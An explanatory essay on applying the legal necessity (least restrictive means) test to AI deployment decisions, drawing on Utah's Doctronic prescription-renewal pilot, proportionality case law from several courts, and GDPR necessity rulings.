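# Applying least restrictive means tests to high-risk AI deployment decisions

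## What the test asks and why anyone would apply it to AI

The least restrictive means test is a legal rule that requires anyone who interferes with another person's rights to show that no less harmful way of reaching the same aim was available. Lawyers also call this requirement necessity. In most countries with constitutional courts, it is one of four questions in the proportionality test, which judges use to decide whether an interference is justified.

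Judges developed the test for police orders and statutes, but a similar question comes up when an organisation deploys an AI system. The organisation usually has a lower-risk alternative, such as a different model, fewer users, a person who approves each decision, or no AI at all. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues for comparing such practicable options and checking whether a less intrusive one could bring the same benefits.

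### A prescription service in Utah

In January 2026, Utah relaxed some of its rules so that the company Doctronic could renew prescriptions with an AI chatbot. The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about medical history and looks up the existing prescription in a national pharmacy database. It then renews the prescription or refers the patient to a doctor, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The service covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

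The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about dose, side effects and interactions, and asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out in reply that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill during the first phase.

In May the state's AI office took up a narrower complaint, that the chatbot sees too little. It works from a dispensing record, which is a list of the drugs that pharmacies have handed out. A full health record would also contain laboratory results, new diagnoses and the notes of a doctor who may since have stopped the drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) sets out three options:

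- Option A: Doctronic may renew a prescription only if it can retrieve the patient's full record, or if the patient accepts a free remote appointment with one of its clinicians.
- Option B: Doctronic must recommend one of those two steps, but a patient who declines both still gets the service and gives a reason for declining.
- Option C: nothing changes.

Option A was the safest of the three. The Office recommended Option B.

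### The four questions

*Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism* (Stone Sweet and Mathews, 2008) describes the questions in the order a judge asks them. A measure that fails any of them fails the whole test.

The judge first asks whether the authority has a legitimate aim, meaning a purpose it is allowed to pursue. Utah easily meets this requirement because it wants patients to get their medicine on time. The Office cites an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking drugs as prescribed.

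The next requirement is suitability, which means that the measure contributes to its aim. A rational connection is enough. An AI service available at any hour plausibly helps people who would otherwise wait weeks for an appointment, though the evidence is thin. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in a status update on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had left most outcome measures for later phases.

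Option A matters for necessity, which depends on whether an available alternative would achieve the aim well enough while doing less harm. The Office thought Option A would shut out too many patients, citing the 22.1% of Utah adults without a primary care provider, but those people could still take the free appointment. The patients who would lose the service are those who have no retrievable record and also refuse to speak to a clinician, and the memorandum does not estimate their number. The Office also thought Option A would add little safety, partly because the list of eligible drugs already excludes those that need routine laboratory monitoring, and partly because a physician was reviewing every renewal. The first reason is a good one, but the second holds only while the review lasts, and ABC News reported in July 2026 that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon.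 The Office therefore did not quite show that Option A was a poor alternative, though it may well have been.

The physician's review is itself a lower-risk alternative to full automation. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, disagreeing with about one in eleven. The sample was small and the physicians were Doctronic's own. In its status update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that, according to Doctronic's analysis, the disagreements reported up to then carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. It is still unclear whether catching these disagreements is worth a physician's time.

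If a measure passes the necessity test, the judge moves on to balancing and asks whether its benefit justifies the remaining harm. The Office concluded that the limited risks left under Option B were probably worth taking for the data the pilot would produce.

### Where the test comes from

In the late eighteenth century, German jurists began to ask how far the state could go in the name of public welfare. One of them, Carl Gottlieb Svarez, told the Prussian crown prince in lectures that the state could demand a sacrifice from an individual only for a clearly more important common good. Svarez also drafted the Prussian General Law of 1794, which made the police responsible for taking "the necessary measures" for peace, security and order. For decades, no court could enforce the word "necessary" against the police. Prussia's Higher Administrative Court opened in 1875, and by the 1880s, Stone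 Sweet and Mathews write, it was annulling police orders under that clause.

Two of the court's cases from 1886 are simple examples of necessity. In one, the police had ordered a landowner to remove a post from the edge of a property because it endangered the public. The court held that lighting the post after dark would be enough. In the other, the police had closed a shop because the owner was supplying brandy without a licence. The court held that this went too far, since only the supply of brandy was unlawful.

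Courts of this period often stopped at necessity. In a 1929 case from Jena, a hunter shot and wounded a fleeing trespasser because he had no other way to stop him. The court held that the shooting was lawful because no milder means was available, and it refused to weigh the wound against the trespass. In 1953 the jurist Rupprecht Krauss pointed out more generally that under necessity alone, a negligible public interest could justify a severe infringement. West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court made balancing a separate step in 1958, in a case about a Bavarian law on pharmacies.

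The test spread from there. Canada's Supreme Court adopted almost the same sequence in *R. v. Oakes* (1986), where it struck down a law that presumed anyone caught with drugs to be a trafficker. That law already failed at suitability, since nobody can infer an intent to sell from a very small quantity. Courts in Israel and South Africa also adopted the test, as did the European Union's Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights. It reached the United Kingdom through European law and displaced an older rule under which judges intervened only against decisions that no rational official could have made. These courts differ considerably in how strictly they apply the necessity step.

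In the United States, courts apply strict scrutiny to the most serious interferences with rights. The government must show that a law is "narrowly tailored" to a "compelling" interest. Narrow tailoring includes a search for less restrictive means, so it overlaps heavily with necessity. American courts have no separate balancing step at the end, although they may do some weighing when they decide whether an interest is compelling.

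### From restricting rights to imposing risks

In all these cases a state restricts what somebody may do and has to justify the restriction. When an organisation deploys an AI system, it exposes other people to a risk, and the test is whether it chose the least risky way to achieve its aim. Everything else about applying the test to AI depends on this change of roles, which is easy to overlook because AI policy also uses the test in its usual form, to protect companies. For example, *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) covers what regulators may demand from the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, where a demand counts as necessary only if no equally effective but less restrictive means exists.

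In the Utah dispute, the test could be used both by Doctronic and against it. If the state had suspended the whole programme, as the medical board wanted, Doctronic could have argued in a German court, like the owner of the brandy shop, that the state needed only to take the dangerous drugs off the list. The Office did propose removing one of them, the heart drug flecainide, and adding screening questions for blood thinners. A patient would apply the same test to Doctronic by asking why it should renew prescriptions without a full record or a physician's approval if it could serve patients just as well with both.

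Private parties have been held to a necessity standard before. Germany's Civil Code has long allowed a person to damage someone else's property to ward off a danger it poses, provided that the damage is necessary and not out of proportion to the danger. The hunter in Jena was also a private citizen. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) applies the test to a deployer's choice between two AI designs for cases in which a model is unsure of its prediction. "Abstention" hides the prediction from the person deciding, while "selective friction" shows it with a warning to take extra care. The paper provisionally finds selective friction less restrictive because it preserves information. If the warnings led staff to override predictions in a biased way, the deployer would have to consider further alternatives, such as better explanations, training, or a duty to record the reason for each override.

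The test is harder to apply to AI in some respects. The landowner in 1886 was certain to lose the post, whereas most patients who use an AI service will come to no harm, so comparing two versions of the service means comparing estimates. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, examined the draft of the EU's AI Act and found that it left most providers of high-risk systems to assess themselves. Companies with no democratic mandate would then partly decide how to balance conflicting values and how much risk is acceptable. Orwat and colleagues also warn that rules meant for judges, who decide after the event and with the whole context in view, are hard to turn into general standards for use beforehand.

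This is a serious objection, though it applies more strongly to balancing than to necessity. A company is badly placed to decide for its patients whether faster renewals are worth a given number of medication errors, because that is a question of values. But which of two workable designs will cause fewer errors is mostly a factual question, and the company probably knows more about it than anyone else.

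### Cost-benefit analysis, precaution and risk thresholds

Cost-benefit analysis is another way to decide whether a system is safe enough to deploy. It adds up the benefits, harms and costs of each option and compares the totals. Suppose, using invented figures for a service like Doctronic's, that full automation and physician approval both give patients 100 units of benefit. Full automation causes 10 units of expected harm to patients and costs 5 to run, which leaves 85. Physician approval causes 4 units of expected harm and costs 15, which leaves 81. Full automation has the higher total, but it fails the necessity question because physician approval gives patients the same benefit with less than half the harm. The totals don't show that the company saves 10 by automating while patients bear 6 more units of harm. Cost still matters under the necessity question, since an alternative that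 nobody can afford to run is not available.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy weighed the total remaining risks of Option B against the total value of the pilot's data. Much of that value lies in informing future policy, while the patients using the service now bear the risks. A reviewer applying the proportionality test would allow that trade-off only at the balancing stage, after the Office had shown that Option A was inadequate.

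The precautionary principle deals with uncertainty. In its common form, it holds that a lack of proof of harm is no reason to delay protecting people. It clearly applies in Utah, where the Office conceded that nobody could yet describe the safety of AI renewals with confidence. A cautious regulator would keep physician approval in place until somebody could. But the principle gives little guidance once good evidence is available. If good data showed that automated renewal causes a small and well-understood number of errors, the case for precaution would weaken, but regulators would still face the necessity question of whether physician approval could prevent those errors at no real loss to patients.

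A risk threshold is a fixed ceiling, such as one serious error in 10,000 renewals. Any system below it passes, even if another system would do the same job with a tenth of the errors. The Office used a looser threshold when it argued that a renewal under Option B rests on about as much information as a pharmacist's emergency refill or a telehealth refill. That comparison may show that the service meets the current standard, but it doesn't show whether a safer version was available. Thresholds do have one advantage over the necessity question alone, as the Jena case illustrates, because they can reject every available option. If all the options are terrible, the least terrible one still passes the necessity question, and only balancing can then rule it out.

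A system can have benefits that exceed its costs, rest on solid evidence and stay under every ceiling, and still fail the proportionality test because a better option was available. This is likely to happen often, because many AI services reduce human control in stages. In September 2026, a company called Nolla Health launched another pilot in Utah, in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne creams. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the plan. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes alone and a physician reviews its prescriptions afterwards, every day. Later, physicians review only a weekly sample. Nolla says that clinicians agree with more than 96% of the system's recommendations, which might satisfy a threshold. Under the necessity question, the company would also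 have to explain what patients gain from letting the AI prescribe before a physician has approved.

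## Choosing how strict the test should be: lessons from the courts

Anyone who writes a necessity test has to decide how much less harm an alternative must do before it counts against the chosen measure, and whether the decision-maker must adopt the better alternative or only consider it seriously. Courts have given different answers, and a regulator or a company could copy any of them for AI. Judges follow their own formulas less closely than textbooks suggest. De Hert (2024), in *Proportionality in Modern Regulatory States Confused about Priorities*, points out that many judgments don't use the structured test, and that scholars disregard these judgments as poorly reasoned.

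### The strict version

The standard example of the strict version of the test comes from a 1994 decision by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court on whether the state could punish people for possessing and dealing in cannabis. Under the court's formula, a law that limits a fundamental right is necessary if the legislature had no equally effective means that would have infringed fundamental rights less, or not at all. In *R. v. Oakes*, also a drug case, Canada's Supreme Court wrote that a measure should impair the right "as little as possible". Israel's Supreme Court wrote that "the least injurious means must be used". In *Necessity and proportionality*, Bilchitz (2014) groups these formulas as the strict interpretation of necessity.

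Least restrictive means tests are strict because a law fails if an equally effective alternative would do even slightly less harm.

The legal theorist Robert Alexy argues that this strictness follows from what rights are. He divides legal norms into rules and principles. A speed limit is a rule, because a driver either keeps to it or breaks it. A principle requires people to achieve something as far as the facts and the law allow. Freedom of trade and public health are both principles, and they often collide. Suppose a legislature adopts measure M1, which promotes health and restricts trade, although M2 is also available.

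1. M2 promotes health exactly as much as M1 and restricts trade less.
2. Under M1, traders therefore have less freedom than they could have had, and nobody is healthier for it.
3. The legislature has to realise freedom of trade as far as the pursuit of health allows. M1 falls short of that, so the legislature may not use it.

Alexy can take these steps without deciding how much lost trade a gain in health is worth, because M2 is better for one of the two principles and no worse for the other.

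Bilchitz objects that "optimisation", Alexy's word for this, is only a metaphor. A firm can optimise profit because it can count money, but nobody can count freedom or health in the same way, so somebody has to judge whether two measures promote health equally. This objection is fair for constitutional law but has less force in some AI cases, where the harm consists of events that a company can count. A prescription service, for example, can compare the number of medication errors under two designs. But if one design caused fewer errors and leaked more patient data, somebody would still have to judge how to weigh the two harms.

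### Adopting the alternative or only considering it

The European Convention on Human Rights allows many interferences with rights only if they are "necessary in a democratic society". Lavrysen (2018), in *On sledgehammers and nutcrackers*, finds two versions of the least restrictive means test in the judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints under the Convention. The substantive version requires a state to use the less harmful means, while the procedural version requires only that the state considered doing so.

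In 2012 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, a panel of 17 judges, twice adopted substantive wording. One case, *Mouvement Raëlien Suisse v. Switzerland*, arose because the city of Neuchâtel refused to let a movement that claims to pass on a message from extraterrestrials put up posters. The poster contained nothing unlawful, but it gave the address of a website that linked to a company offering cloning services, and the authorities were also worried about sexual abuse by some members. The Grand Chamber wrote that authorities who restrict fundamental rights must choose the means that cause "the least possible prejudice" to them, but it upheld the ban by nine votes to eight.

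The majority thought that the city had met this requirement because it had banned only the posters and left the movement free to run its website and hand out leaflets. That compares the ban with harsher measures, such as closing the website, and almost any measure looks restrained beside a harsher one. Testing necessity requires comparing the ban with milder measures, such as allowing the posters without the web address and telephone number. An AI company could use the majority's reasoning to defend removing human review for most drugs by pointing out that it might have removed it for all of them.

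Two months later the Grand Chamber used even firmer wording in *Nada v Switzerland (GC)*. For a measure to count as necessary, the possibility of a less damaging alternative that fulfils the same aim "must be ruled out". Switzerland had enforced United Nations counter-terrorism sanctions that confined an elderly Italian businessman for nearly seven years to an Italian enclave of about 1.6 square kilometres inside Switzerland, according to Monckton Chambers' *Implementation of UN Sanctions must respect human rights* (2012). This time the judges unanimously found a violation.

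Seven months later, the Grand Chamber set aside the question of milder alternatives. The group Animal Defenders International wanted to show a television advertisement with a girl playing a caged primate, but the United Kingdom's ban on political advertising prevented it. In 2001 the court had unanimously ruled for a Swiss animal rights group in a nearly identical case. In *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), it ruled for the state by nine votes to eight.

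Ó Fathaigh (2013), in *Case Law Strasbourg Animal Defenders v UK*, traces the change to the majority's decision to class the ban as a "general measure", a new category for rules that apply to defined situations whatever the facts of the individual case. The group argued that the central question was whether Parliament could have adopted less restrictive rules. The majority replied that the core issue was whether Parliament had stayed within its "margin of appreciation", the Strasbourg term for deference.

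To decide that, the judges looked at how carefully Parliament and the British courts had examined the ban, the reasons for it, and the risk of abuse if Parliament relaxed it. They gave great weight to the long consultation that preceded the law. They also accepted that wealthy bodies could get round a looser ban by using small campaign groups as fronts. This is a good reason for a general rule, since an exemption for small charities would force officials to work out each time who was really paying. Ó Fathaigh objects that the approach appears in none of the earlier advertising cases and that the applicant's brief had not really discussed it.

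#### Two cases from 2018

In *Gülbahar Özer and Yusuf Özer v. Turkey* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights heard a case about two cousins, aged 24 and 15, whom soldiers had killed in south-east Turkey. Their parents were taking the coffins to Siirt when soldiers stopped them and seized the bodies, on orders the provincial governor had given after disturbances at the Siirt cemetery. One parent asked to hold the burial in the city of Batman instead. The governor refused, and officials buried both bodies in Eruh at 1.45 in the morning, without a religious ceremony.

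The judges repeated the substantive formula from *Nada*, but their reasoning on the facts was procedural. They found a violation because of Turkey's "failure to give due consideration to any alternatives". Nobody had given a reason for rejecting Batman, and neither the officials nor the Turkish courts had considered delaying the burial or letting close relatives attend.

In the same month the European Court of Human Rights (2018) ruled on a complaint by Hungary's United Civil Aviation Trade Union. The union had planned a protest against pay cuts on a part of the road to Budapest airport that traffic did not use, and expected 50 to 100 people. The police banned the protest because they thought it would endanger traffic and block access to the airport. Lavrysen sees a clearly procedural test in the judgment: the police had a duty to consider other arrangements and propose them to the organisers,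 but went straight to a ban. Three judges dissented on this point, partly because they thought the police had suggested another location.

#### Judge Lemmens's objection

Judge Lemmens (2018), in *Gülbahar Özer and Yusuf Özer v. Turkey*, agreed that there was a violation in the burial case but objected to the formula in a separate opinion. Taken literally, the formula would make only the mildest option lawful. Yet the court has held since 1976 that "necessary" does not mean "indispensable", so states can normally choose among several acceptable measures. Lemmens also thought that the court should not have to identify the mildest one, and doubted that two of the alternatives the majority had named would have answered the parents' complaints. Under this approach, a state's failure to use milder means is one factor among others, but a complete failure to consider them can still be decisive when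 the measure is this extreme.

Other Grand Chamber rulings take a similar approach. Lemmens cites *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), which mentions less restrictive means only as an example of what the court may check, and *Garib v. the Netherlands* (2017), which follows *Animal Defenders*. In *L.B. v. Hungary* (2023), the Grand Chamber found a violation largely because parliament had not examined whether the tax authority needed to publish the home addresses of people with large tax debts.

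Lemmens's worry about competence doesn't apply to every case. Strasbourg Observers (2013) describes *Saint-Paul Luxembourg S.A. v. Luxembourg*, in which an investigating judge ordered a search of a newspaper's offices to find out who had written an article signed "Domingos Martins". The official list of journalists didn't include that exact name, but it did include a "De Araujo Martins Domingos Alberto" who worked for the same newspaper. The Strasbourg court held that the judge could have started with a less restrictive way of confirming the author's identity, and it ended its analysis there, which Strasbourg Observers calls very exceptional. Lemmens objected in that case too, but any outsider could see the milder step, and it would have taken almost no effort.

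#### The trouble with procedural review

Lavrysen sees a dilemma in the procedural version. If the court accepts any sign that officials considered alternatives, officials can pass with a token effort, and the court abandons its job of protecting rights. If the court checks whether officials considered the alternatives properly, it has to judge how good those alternatives were, which makes the review substantive in practice. The judges in the airport case could not agree whether the police had considered alternatives at all, and Lavrysen suspects that their actual disagreement was about the substance of the case. Lavrysen still thinks the procedural version may suit the court best, because governments have been pushing back against the court's authority.

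A reviewer can avoid part of this dilemma by checking things that leave little room for opinion, such as whether the decision-maker responded to every alternative the affected people had proposed, and did so before acting. The Turkish governor would have failed this check on Batman, whether or not Batman was a good solution.

### How American courts apply the test and avoid it

American judges first choose a level of scrutiny based on the right at stake and the type of law. They normally apply a least restrictive means test only at the highest level.

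Two federal statutes require that search in religious cases. The Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993 applies when the federal government substantially burdens someone's religious practice, and a 2000 act gives prisoners similar protection. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the owners of a craft-store chain objected on religious grounds to a rule that made their company's health plan cover certain contraceptives. The Supreme Court assumed that the government's aim was compelling but ruled 5–4 for the company, because the government already had a less restrictive arrangement for religious non-profits, whose insurers paid for the contraceptives separately.

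In *Holt v. Hobbs* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for a Muslim prisoner whom Arkansas had forbidden to grow a half-inch beard. Arkansas argued that prisoners could hide contraband in beards or change their appearance by shaving. The justices answered that guards could search the beard and photograph the prisoner with and without it. Arkansas already allowed quarter-inch beards for prisoners with skin conditions, and most other American prison systems allowed half an inch.

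In both cases somebody was already using an alternative like the one the Court had in mind, so the justices did not have to invent one and guess whether it would work. The same will often be true of AI deployments. Doctronic began in Utah with physician review, so it can hardly claim that such review is impossible, although it could argue that review would become too slow or expensive as the number of patients grew.

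In free speech cases, the Supreme Court has sometimes avoided the search for less restrictive alternatives by choosing a lower level of scrutiny. *Board of Trustees of the State University of New York v. Fox* (1989) concerned a university rule restricting commercial sales on campus. Campus police had arrested a saleswoman who was demonstrating housewares in a student's room and would not leave. The Court held that a restriction on commercial speech needs only a reasonable fit between its aim and its means. The university still had to justify its rule, but it did not have to show that the rule was the least restrictive option.

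*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), a more important example, concerned a Texas law that requires websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. In 2004 the Court had kept a federal law with a similar aim on hold because filtering software might protect children with less burden on adults. The challengers in Texas made the same argument. Six justices held that the Texas law needed to pass only intermediate scrutiny because it burdened adults only incidentally, and that under this standard the possibility of using filters did not make the law invalid. The three dissenters would have applied strict scrutiny, but thought the law might have passed that test too.

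The majority said that laws almost never survive strict scrutiny, and worried that applying it would also endanger long-standing age checks in shops. Judges will look for reasons not to apply a test that nearly every measure fails.

### Is the strict version too strong?

In 1979, the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois requirement that new parties gather more signatures to run in Chicago than to run in the whole state. Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result but disliked the talk of least drastic means. He wrote that a judge "would be unimaginative indeed" who could not think of something a little less drastic in almost any situation and vote to strike the law down.

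Bilchitz illustrates the point with a German rule that made tobacco companies print health warnings on cigarette packets. Alexy treats it as an easy case because the burden on the companies is minor and smoking greatly damages health. Bilchitz thinks Alexy reaches this conclusion too quickly. The state could have made the companies contribute to public education or an advertising campaign, which would very likely work better without interfering with their packaging. A court that applied the strict version might then have to strike down the warnings, replacing the legislature's judgement with its own.

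The example is weaker than it looks because Bilchitz gives no evidence that campaigns work better than warnings, and a compulsory payment also interferes with the companies' rights, perhaps more seriously. The size of the warning gives Bilchitz a better argument. Whatever size the law required, a slightly smaller warning would have taken up less of the packet, and if the difference were a millimetre, nobody could show that the smaller warning worked any worse. The same argument could then be made against the smaller warning, and repeated until there was no warning left.

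#### A ban on unnecessary sacrifice

Alexy has replied that the strict version requires less than critics suppose. It is "simply a ban on unnecessary sacrifices of constitutional rights", and a legislature may still pursue its goal by the milder means, an equally mild one or a still milder one. Bilchitz objects that the replacement must itself be the mildest means available, so the choice Alexy offers is an illusion.

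Bilchitz is right about that, but the legislature keeps considerable freedom of another kind, because it decides how much health protection it wants. A milder measure that provides less protection is not a reason to reject its choice. This freedom doesn't solve the problem of the shrinking warning, though, because each smaller size seems to provide as much protection as the last.

#### Asking for less evidence

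Governments can rarely prove that no milder means would have worked. Canada's Supreme Court has acknowledged that government decisions rest on "a mix of conjecture, fragmentary knowledge, general experience" and the like, and it accepts a "reasonable basis" for thinking a measure necessary. Some Israeli judges presume that a law is constitutional until the challenger identifies a specific, clear alternative. Bilchitz objects that these courts keep an unrealistic standard but weaken it by relaxing the evidence they require, which leaves unclear what the evidence must prove and makes their decisions arbitrary.

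Bilchitz's criticism goes too far as a general objection. Every test needs some standard of proof, and criminal courts separate what the accused did from how sure the court must be. The criticism does apply to the Israeli presumption, which lets a court skip the search for an alternative whenever the challenger can't design one, as most patients who use an AI service can't.

The same Israeli opinion contains a better solution, which Bilchitz does not take up. Justice Goldberg wrote that the alternative must infringe the right "in a manner that is significantly less". This changes the standard itself, as Bilchitz wants, and it solves the problem of the shrinking warning, because a millimetre is not a significant difference.

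#### Deference

Courts can also keep the strict formula but give the legislature some discretion in judging whether a law meets it. The German court did this in the cannabis case, immediately after stating its formula, and upheld the ban. It said it could review the legislature's judgment of what is necessary only to a limited extent, which depends on the subject, how clearly anyone can judge the matter and the interests at stake. *Mouvement Raëlien* also combines demanding language about the least possible prejudice with a broad margin of appreciation.

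Bilchitz thinks it makes no sense to leave the question to the body whose measure is under review. The German criteria are also so vague that courts can defer in the controversial cases where people most need protection. Bilchitz would give the government's expertise a smaller role, as a reason to side with it when the evidence is finely balanced. He would also relax the standard so that an alternative counts if it achieves the aim in a "real and substantial manner".

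This is the most convincing of Bilchitz's three objections, and it applies even more strongly to companies. Judges defer to legislatures partly because legislators are elected and partly because they know more about policy. Only the second reason can apply to a company that deploys AI, and the company usually makes money from the option under review.

### What each version would demand of an AI deployer

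Take Doctronic's planned move to fully automated renewals.

Under the strict version, the company would have to show that no available alternative serves patients equally well with even slightly less expected harm. Physician approval is the obvious alternative, but there are many others. Physicians could check 20% of renewals, or 21%, and the chatbot could refer a patient to a doctor when its uncertainty reaches 5%, or 4%. AI systems have many such settings, so the judge Blackmun described could find a less harmful alternative even more easily than in election law. The company would also fail the test whenever a marginally safer model came out.

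A substantive version of the test with Goldberg's threshold would require Doctronic to adopt an alternative only if it did significantly less harm. If physician approval prevented serious medication errors and patients got their drugs just as quickly, Doctronic would have to keep the approval step, however carefully the company had argued for dropping it. If physicians caught only trivial problems, Doctronic could drop the step. To tell which is true, the company would need to find out what would have happened to patients if nobody had caught the AI's mistakes, not just count how often physicians disagree with the AI.

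The procedural version would require Doctronic to set out the main alternatives before the change, respond to those that patients and the medical board had proposed, and give its reasons. The Utah AI office's memorandum on the three options is a fair model, despite its gaps. This version takes little effort to apply and leaves a record that others can criticise, but a company can pass it and still choose the more harmful design.

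A deployer could also ask a reviewer to treat its policy as a general measure, as the Strasbourg court did with the advertising ban. Doctronic would then have to justify its list of eligible drugs as a whole rather than for each patient, by showing that it had consulted widely and that exceptions would invite abuse. This approach makes sense when cases are hard to tell apart or when people could easily cheat the checks. It is hard to defend when the software can easily tell cases apart, and Doctronic's chatbot already asks every patient about medical history.

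With American-style levels, a regulator would decide in advance which version of the test applies to which deployments. It could require procedural review where an AI system can do only minor harm, and add the substantive version with Goldberg's threshold where the system could seriously injure someone. That seems the most sensible combination, but *Paxton* suggests that companies would attack it by disputing the level, for instance by arguing that an AI that renews a prescription is not really prescribing.

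## How data protection authorities look for a less intrusive way

Data protection authorities routinely apply a necessity test to private organisations, which constitutional courts seldom do. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires a legal ground for every use of personal data. Five of the six grounds apply only if the use is "necessary". AI systems that deal with people nearly always process personal data, so authorities have had to decide several times whether an organisation may use an automated system when an ordinary alternative exists.

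### The procedure in eight steps

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. It published a necessity toolkit in 2017 and guidelines on proportionality in 2019, both for officials who draft EU laws, though a company could follow the same procedure. The quick guide by the EDPS (2020) reduces it to eight steps:

1. Describe the measure factually.
2. Identify the rights it limits.
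3. Define its objective.
4. Choose the option that is effective and least intrusive.
5. Assess how important the objective is and whether the measure meets it.
6. Assess how many people the measure affects, what data it uses and for how long, and how much it reveals about their private lives.
7. Weigh the benefit against the interference.
8. If the measure fails, look for safeguards that could save it, such as a narrower scope, an expiry date or independent oversight.

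Steps 1 to 4 test necessity, and steps 5 to 8 test what the EDPS calls proportionality, which corresponds roughly to balancing. Under the EDPS (2019) guidelines, a measure that fails at step 4 does not go on to step 5, and its drafters should change it before proposing it.

A case from a school in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, illustrates the first four steps. The system to be described was a camera that, for three weeks in 2018, recorded 22 pupils as they entered a classroom, and software that matched their faces to stored images. The right at stake was the protection of personal data, and the GDPR gives special protection to biometric data that identifies a person. The aim was to record attendance. The school board estimated that calling the register took ten minutes a lesson and that automation would save 17,280 hours a year. The obvious alternative was to keep calling the register.

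In August 2019 Sweden's data protection authority fined the board 200,000 kronor, then nearly €20,000. It found that the school could check attendance in ways that intruded less on the pupils, and that their consent was invalid because they depended on the school. Calling the register is an equally effective alternative if the aim was only to know who was present, but it saves none of those 17,280 hours. If the aim was to save teachers' time, the proper comparison was with something like a card reader.

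The EDPS adds a requirement that AI deployers could copy. Before proposing a new measure, drafters must find out how well the existing ones work and whether enforcing or extending them would be enough. The EDPS does not regard the test as properly done without this step. Drafters can then credit the new measure only with what it adds to the existing ones. One of the guidelines' examples is a 2018 judgment about a psychologist's report on an asylum seeker's sexual orientation. The EU's Court of Justice held that officials did not need such a report to confirm the applicant's account, since they could judge whether the account was consistent and plausible. The existing measure in that case was an official's own judgement, which AI systems also often replace.

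The EDPS puts the check for existing measures in step 5, after the search for the least intrusive option. An existing measure is the first alternative anyone should consider, so the check belongs in step 4.

### Two cases that a milder option decided

In 2010 the Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in *Schecke* on EU legislation that required every member state to publish online the name of every recipient of farm aid and the exact amount received. The farmers who complained said that aid made up 30% to 70% of recipients' income, so anyone could work out roughly what they earned. They thought anonymous statistics would satisfy the public. The EU institutions and several governments replied that a list limited to large payments would mislead taxpayers into thinking that only big farms received aid.

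The Court struck the rules down as far as they concerned individual people. Nothing showed that the institutions had considered publishing only some names, based on how long or how often people received aid, or what kind and how much. They could have added general information about everyone else. Not considering this option was a procedural failure, much like the Turkish governor's failure to consider another burial place. But the Court also made a substantive finding that one could envisage less harmful measures that would "still contribute effectively" to the aims. This is a lenient standard for the alternative, because a partial list gives taxpayers less information than a full one.

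The Court upheld the rules for companies that received aid, partly because officials would otherwise have had to check whether each company's name identified a person, which it considered an unreasonable administrative burden. An alternative can therefore fail because it takes too much work, even if it would protect some people better.

SCL's *Transparency and Publication of Personal Data* quotes the Advocate General, the Court's adviser in the case, who had also argued that the institutions' aims were too vague to settle which form of publication was least intrusive. The answer depended on which aim was put first.

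In the simpler case of *Mousse* (2025), the French rail company SNCF Connect made customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when they bought a ticket online. The association Mousse complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, which rejected the complaint in 2021. Mousse went to court, and the French judges referred the question to the CJEU. The CJEU's *GDPR and rail transport* (2025) explains that a railway does not need to know a customer's presumed gender to carry out a transport contract, since it could greet everyone with a neutral phrase. The Court called this "a workable and less intrusive solution".

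Courthouse News reports that the Advocate General pointed out that SNCF already used gender-neutral phrases. As in the American case about the prisoner's beard, the judges did not have to guess whether the alternative would work. The CNIL still missed this alternative, which suggests that an authority can overlook even an easy one when the practice under review is very familiar.

### Less intrusive or least intrusive?

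Courts and authorities use "less intrusive" and "least intrusive" almost interchangeably. Dekhuijzen and De Hert (2025), in *Clarifying the Necessity Requirement in Proportionality Testing*, examine the difference. LSTS, the Brussels research group to which both belong, summarises where each standard applies in the GDPR:

- Under Article 6(1)(f), an organisation may use personal data without consent if this is necessary for a legitimate interest and people's rights do not outweigh that interest. Here the CJEU looks for *less* intrusive means.
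- Under Article 5(1)(c), known as data minimisation, personal data must be limited to what is necessary for the purpose, whatever the legal ground. This requires the *least* intrusive means.

The CJEU's usual formula for legitimate interests is that using data is necessary only if the interest "cannot reasonably be achieved just as effectively by other means less restrictive" of people's rights. *Response to EDPB Recommendations 2/2025*, by the law professor Novovic, lists seven judgments that contain this formula, including *Mousse*. Its main point is that an alternative must both intrude less and work as well.

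The Court checks whether a less intrusive alternative would work. In *Rīgas satiksme* (2017), a transport company in Riga wanted to sue a taxi passenger who had damaged one of its trolleybuses, and asked the police for more than the passenger's name. The Court accepted that a name alone would not identify the person precisely enough. In a 2024 case, where the Dutch tennis association had passed its members' data to sponsors, the Court told the national judges to consider whether the association could have asked the members for consent first, according to Cornerstone Barristers' *The Court of Justice of the European Union decides that commercial interests*.

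In theory, a test for a "less" intrusive option gives the same result as a test for the "least" intrusive one if it is applied often enough. Suppose a gym can record staff attendance with a face scan, a fob that logs every door, or a fob that logs only arrival and departure, and that all three work equally well. The face scan fails because the door-logging fob is less intrusive, and the door-logging fob then fails because the simple fob is less intrusive. The gym is left with the least intrusive option. Bilchitz raised this objection to Alexy's claim that legislatures keep a choice.

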